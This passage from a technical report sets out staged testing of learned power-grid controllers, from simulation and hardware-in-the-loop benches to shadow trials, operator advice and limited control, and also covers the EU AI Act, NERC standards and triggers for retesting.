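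Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong grid data. On smaller grids, they trained controllers with errors of up to 20% in the impedance of every line (its opposition to current) and tested them on the correct model. The controllers still corrected the voltages, but were sometimes worse at reducing energy losses. The researchers also counted how much equipment a controller adjusted, which matters because transformers wear out with use. One controller adjusted all 17 adjustable transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 cases. With the strongest version of an added reward for leaving equipment alone, it adjusted 11 or fewer.

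The other option is to test in a simulator that models faster physics. *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained controllers for three connected microgrids in a simulator that leaves out some fast behaviour of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. It then tested them in a more detailed simulator with steps of 50 microseconds. When the voltage settings of three main inverters were all too low, the system became unstable without the controllers but stayed within bounds with them. The published results from the detailed simulator cover only a few disturbances, compared with 300 in the first simulator.

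Detailed simulation is too slow to replace the earlier tests. A real-time simulator takes a full day to simulate one day of grid operation, which contains 1.7 billion steps of 50 microseconds. Supporting the claim that a controller fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 days requires 2,995 days without a failure, which would take more than eight years to simulate on one machine. As with the Iberian scenario, the tester reruns only the worst cases and a random sample of the cases the controller passed.

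The controller should not advance if the detailed simulator shows a limit violation that the fast one missed. If many of the randomly chosen cases that passed in the fast simulator fail in the detailed one, the fast simulator is too inaccurate for the earlier results to count, and the tester has to improve it and repeat the tests.

### Real hardware on a simulated grid

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real equipment exchanges signals with a grid simulated in real time. The equipment may be the computer that will run the controller, or the relays that protect the lines. In the "power" version, an amplifier supplies the simulated voltage to real inverters at full power, and their response feeds back into the simulation. The microgrid study also uses the term "hardware-in-the-loop", but its grid and inverters were both simulated.

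*OptiQU* (2026), a project on voltage and reactive power control, describes a power hardware-in-the-loop setup that connects solar inverters, car chargers and batteries in a laboratory to a simulation of the rest of the grid. The setup also imitates the communication links between the controllers and the equipment. The project validates all its algorithms there before using them in the field.

The test bench can distort the result because the link between hardware and simulation adds a delay that the real grid does not have. *Hardware-Based Microgrid Coupled to Real-Time Simulated Power Grids* (2024) checked this for a physical microgrid and found that the delay depended only on the simulator's time step and did not significantly affect accuracy. A tester should make the same check before attributing an oscillation to the controller.

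Reasons to stop at this stage include a command that arrives after its deadline, a relay that trips in response to the controller's action, and an oscillation between the controller and a device. The tester should also cut the communication link during an outage, because a simulator in which every message arrives can't show what the controller does when messages don't arrive.

### Running on live data without acting

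In the next stage, the controller receives live measurements and proposes actions, but nobody carries them out. The best-documented trial took place in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company in China. Diao, Shi and colleagues installed software there in November 2019 and described it in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (2020). Every five minutes, the software read the state of the grid of 45 substations and about 100 lines around the city of Zhangjiagang and proposed voltage settings for five power plants.

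Between 3 December and 13 January, the researchers collected 7,249 snapshots of the grid. They report valid proposals for 99.41% of them, which leaves about 43 without a valid proposal. In 1,019 snapshots, at least one voltage was outside its limits. The proposals fully corrected the voltages in 1,014 of these and improved them in the other five. They also reduced energy losses by an average of 3.6%.

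These outcomes are a power-flow program's calculations of what each proposal would have done. The paper describes a pilot with automatic control only as "underway", so the controller apparently did not act on the grid during the trial.

The data have two weaknesses. About 40% of the 12,096 five-minute intervals in the 42 days are missing. The paper doesn't explain why, but it says training used only snapshots for which the power-flow calculation reached a solution. If the missing snapshots failed this check, they could include the most stressed cases. The researchers also duplicated the snapshots and shuffled them before splitting them into training and test data. With three copies of each, about 96% of the test snapshots would also have had a copy in the training data.

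In a follow-up, *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) added the baseline that the first trial lacks by comparing learned controllers with a program that tried random voltage settings in a simulator until one worked. They used 10,433 snapshots from the same control centre, all with limit violations, and kept 1,000 for testing.

| Method | Test cases unsolved | Average attempts per solved case |
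|---|---|---|
| Random settings, up to 1,000 attempts | 13 | 12.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, with random variation | 16 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, one fixed answer | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation of successful random settings | 21 | 1 |

At least nine of the 22 cases that the fixed reinforcement-learning policy failed to solve had a solution, because the random program failed in only 13. At one second per calculation, twelve attempts would take 12 seconds, well within the five-minute interval. The learned controllers were faster, but the extra speed helped little in this task. Zhou and colleagues also split the snapshots at random, so a test case could come from five minutes after a training case. Holding back whole weeks for testing would be stricter.

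A trial in which the controller proposes actions but doesn't carry them out can't test a sequence of its decisions. If it proposes a switch at noon and the operator ignores it, the 12:05 measurements reflect the operator's decision. The trial can still test the simulator, because whenever an operator switches a line, the tester can compare the simulator's predicted flows with the measured ones. If the errors reach 8% and the controller's safeguard allows for only 5%, the trial has to stop until the margin is wider. Unsafe proposals, poor handling of missing measurements, and results worse than the operators' own are also reasons to stop.

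### Advising operators

TenneT's GridOptions tool shows how a company can introduce advice to operators gradually, although it uses optimisation rather than a learned controller. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* that it proposes configurations for nine substations on the evening before the day of operation, when operators can wait an hour for an answer. A fast approximate calculation narrows the possible configurations to about 20 to 30 plans for the day. TenneT's own simulator then checks these plans with full alternating-current power flows, and the operator chooses one.

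The developers report that the plans significantly improved on strategies the operators already knew. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), even simple plans could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. The full power-flow check is important because the approximation can be far off. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by Britain's system operator, NESO, puts the error at typically 1–2%, but sometimes up to about 25%. A line that the approximation shows at 85% of its limit could therefore be at 106%.

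NESO also warns that operators have to carry out a set of topology actions as a whole, because the benefit was calculated for the full set and may not hold for part of it. An operator who accepts only two of three switching actions is therefore using an untested plan. A three-action plan has only six incomplete versions, so the tester can simulate them all and mark the dangerous ones.

Before the controller gives advice on the real grid, the tester can insert bad proposals into sessions on the training simulator to measure how often operators catch them. If operators accept 5 of 20, they catch only 75%, which would be a reason not to go further if the failure-rate calculation assumed 90%. Another reason would be that operators need longer to check a proposal than an emergency allows.

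### Acting within narrow limits

The Jiangsu pilot was meant to let a learned controller switch capacitors and reactors, which raise and lower the voltage, in one small zone. Diao and colleagues report no results from it. NESO's review, based on interviews with nine grid operators and six suppliers, found that topology tools were confined to test environments or limited control-room support, and that machine learning was at an early stage.

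If a controller's actions are restricted enough, a tester can check all of them. Six capacitors that are each on or off have 64 combinations. If all 64 keep the voltage within its band at every expected level of demand and after any single outage, the controller cannot choose one that breaks the voltage limit in those conditions. The tester still has to limit how often the controller may switch and check the transitions in a dynamic simulator. The trial should end if a violation occurs that the calculation had ruled out, or if an attempt to return control to the operator fails.

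A successful trial provides little evidence about rare failures. If each day counts as an independent run, a year without a failure is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about three failures a year. If only four relevant outages occur in that year and the controller handles them all, its failure rate on such outages could still be as high as 53% at the same confidence level. Live trials are better at revealing errors in the simulator than at estimating the failure rate, so they can't replace the simulated tests.

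### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55, which helps interpret the list, describes components that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the system can function without.

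The Act does not mention grid controllers, so the classification depends on what a controller does. One that sheds load to prevent a cascade probably meets the definition. One that only reduces energy losses, with independent protection against every dangerous action, has a better case for falling outside it. A controller that runs the grid all day is harder to classify, because its failure could endanger people but the grid may depend on it to function. Article 6 exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that only do preparatory work, but an advisory tool that recommends switching actions in an emergency would probably not meet that condition.

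Article 9 requires a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system before it enters service, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. A grid company that develops a controller for its own use counts as the provider.

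Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from interaction with people or other systems. If it continues to learn in use, the provider must address the risk that its outputs distort its future training data. Where appropriate, the system must also have protections against inputs designed to make it fail. Gaming by market participants is not clearly covered, because the cybersecurity duty concerns unauthorised third parties, and a power plant operator that submits a valid bid is authorised.

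Neither article sets a numerical pass mark. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for the most capable general-purpose AI models, not for grid controllers, though a provider would find it hard to show that a controller resists hostile inputs without testing it on some. For electricity supply, providers normally assess their own compliance without an outside body. Someone judging a controller should therefore ask which thresholds the provider chose and why.

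A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety laws. The earlier date therefore applies to a controller that a grid company uses as a safety component.

### Standards and guidance in North America

The binding rules in the United States are the reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves. They apply regardless of how an operator reaches its decisions. Standard TOP-001 requires transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes and correct violations of the most critical limits within a set time. PER-003 requires certified people in the main real-time operating positions. CIP-010 requires tests before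 certain changes to the most critical control systems, but those tests check whether security controls still work and don't assess the quality of a controller's decisions.

Other publications are guidance. In 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. That year, the US Department of Energy also assessed the risks of AI for energy infrastructure, distinguishing unintended failures from attacks on AI systems, hostile uses of AI and compromised software supply chains. In 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and international partners published principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, and recommended human oversight and fail-safe arrangements. None of these standards or publications sets a pass mark for a learned grid controller or requires adversarial testing of one.

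*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is an industry briefing published by the International Society of Automation, but it is not the society's official position. The briefing says the lack of regulatory guidance makes companies hesitate to invest. It proposes restricting AI that affects the balancing of supply and demand or the work of reliability coordinators, who oversee the grid across a region, and assessing other uses in generation, transmission and distribution case by case.

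The briefing is more favourable to machine learning than to generative AI because machine learning can be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. This makes failures easier to reproduce but doesn't prevent them. A fixed neural network can still respond badly to a small change in its measurements, as the input searches showed. The briefing also notes that US regulations typically bind the companies that own and operate infrastructure, not their suppliers. A grid company should therefore use the purchase contract to secure access to any controller parameters or saved training versions it needs for its tests.

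### When to test again

Before the controller enters service, the operator should agree on the triggers for retesting and assign someone to watch for them. The table gives a starting point for each trigger.

| Trigger | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Retraining | All simulated tests, including those with the safeguard, then live data without acting |
| New line, power station or large load | Outage sweep, input search and second simulator |
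| Changed market or redispatch rules | Gaming test with newly trained agents |
| Failure in service | Reproduction of the failure in simulation |

Frequent retraining is the hardest trigger to handle. The Jiangsu researchers updated their controller twice a week, so their six-week record covers about a dozen versions, none of which ran for more than a few days. It is safer to keep the tested version in use while the new one runs beside it without acting. Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if the provider planned and documented them in the first assessment. The technical reasons for testing still apply to these exempt changes.

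NESO lists fragility to network change as a general weakness of machine learning, so new equipment matters even if the controller stays the same. A change in market rules may make a previously unprofitable strategy profitable without changing any power flows, so the tester has to train new agents rather than replay the old ones.

After a failure in service, the operator should return to the previous control method and save the measurements, the proposed actions and the exact version of the software. The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The tester then replays the event in the simulator. If the failure recurs, the tester adds the case to the permanent test set and searches for similar ones. If the controller succeeds in the replay, the simulator is missing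 something, and the tester has to find out which of the controller's earlier passes depended on the same omission.
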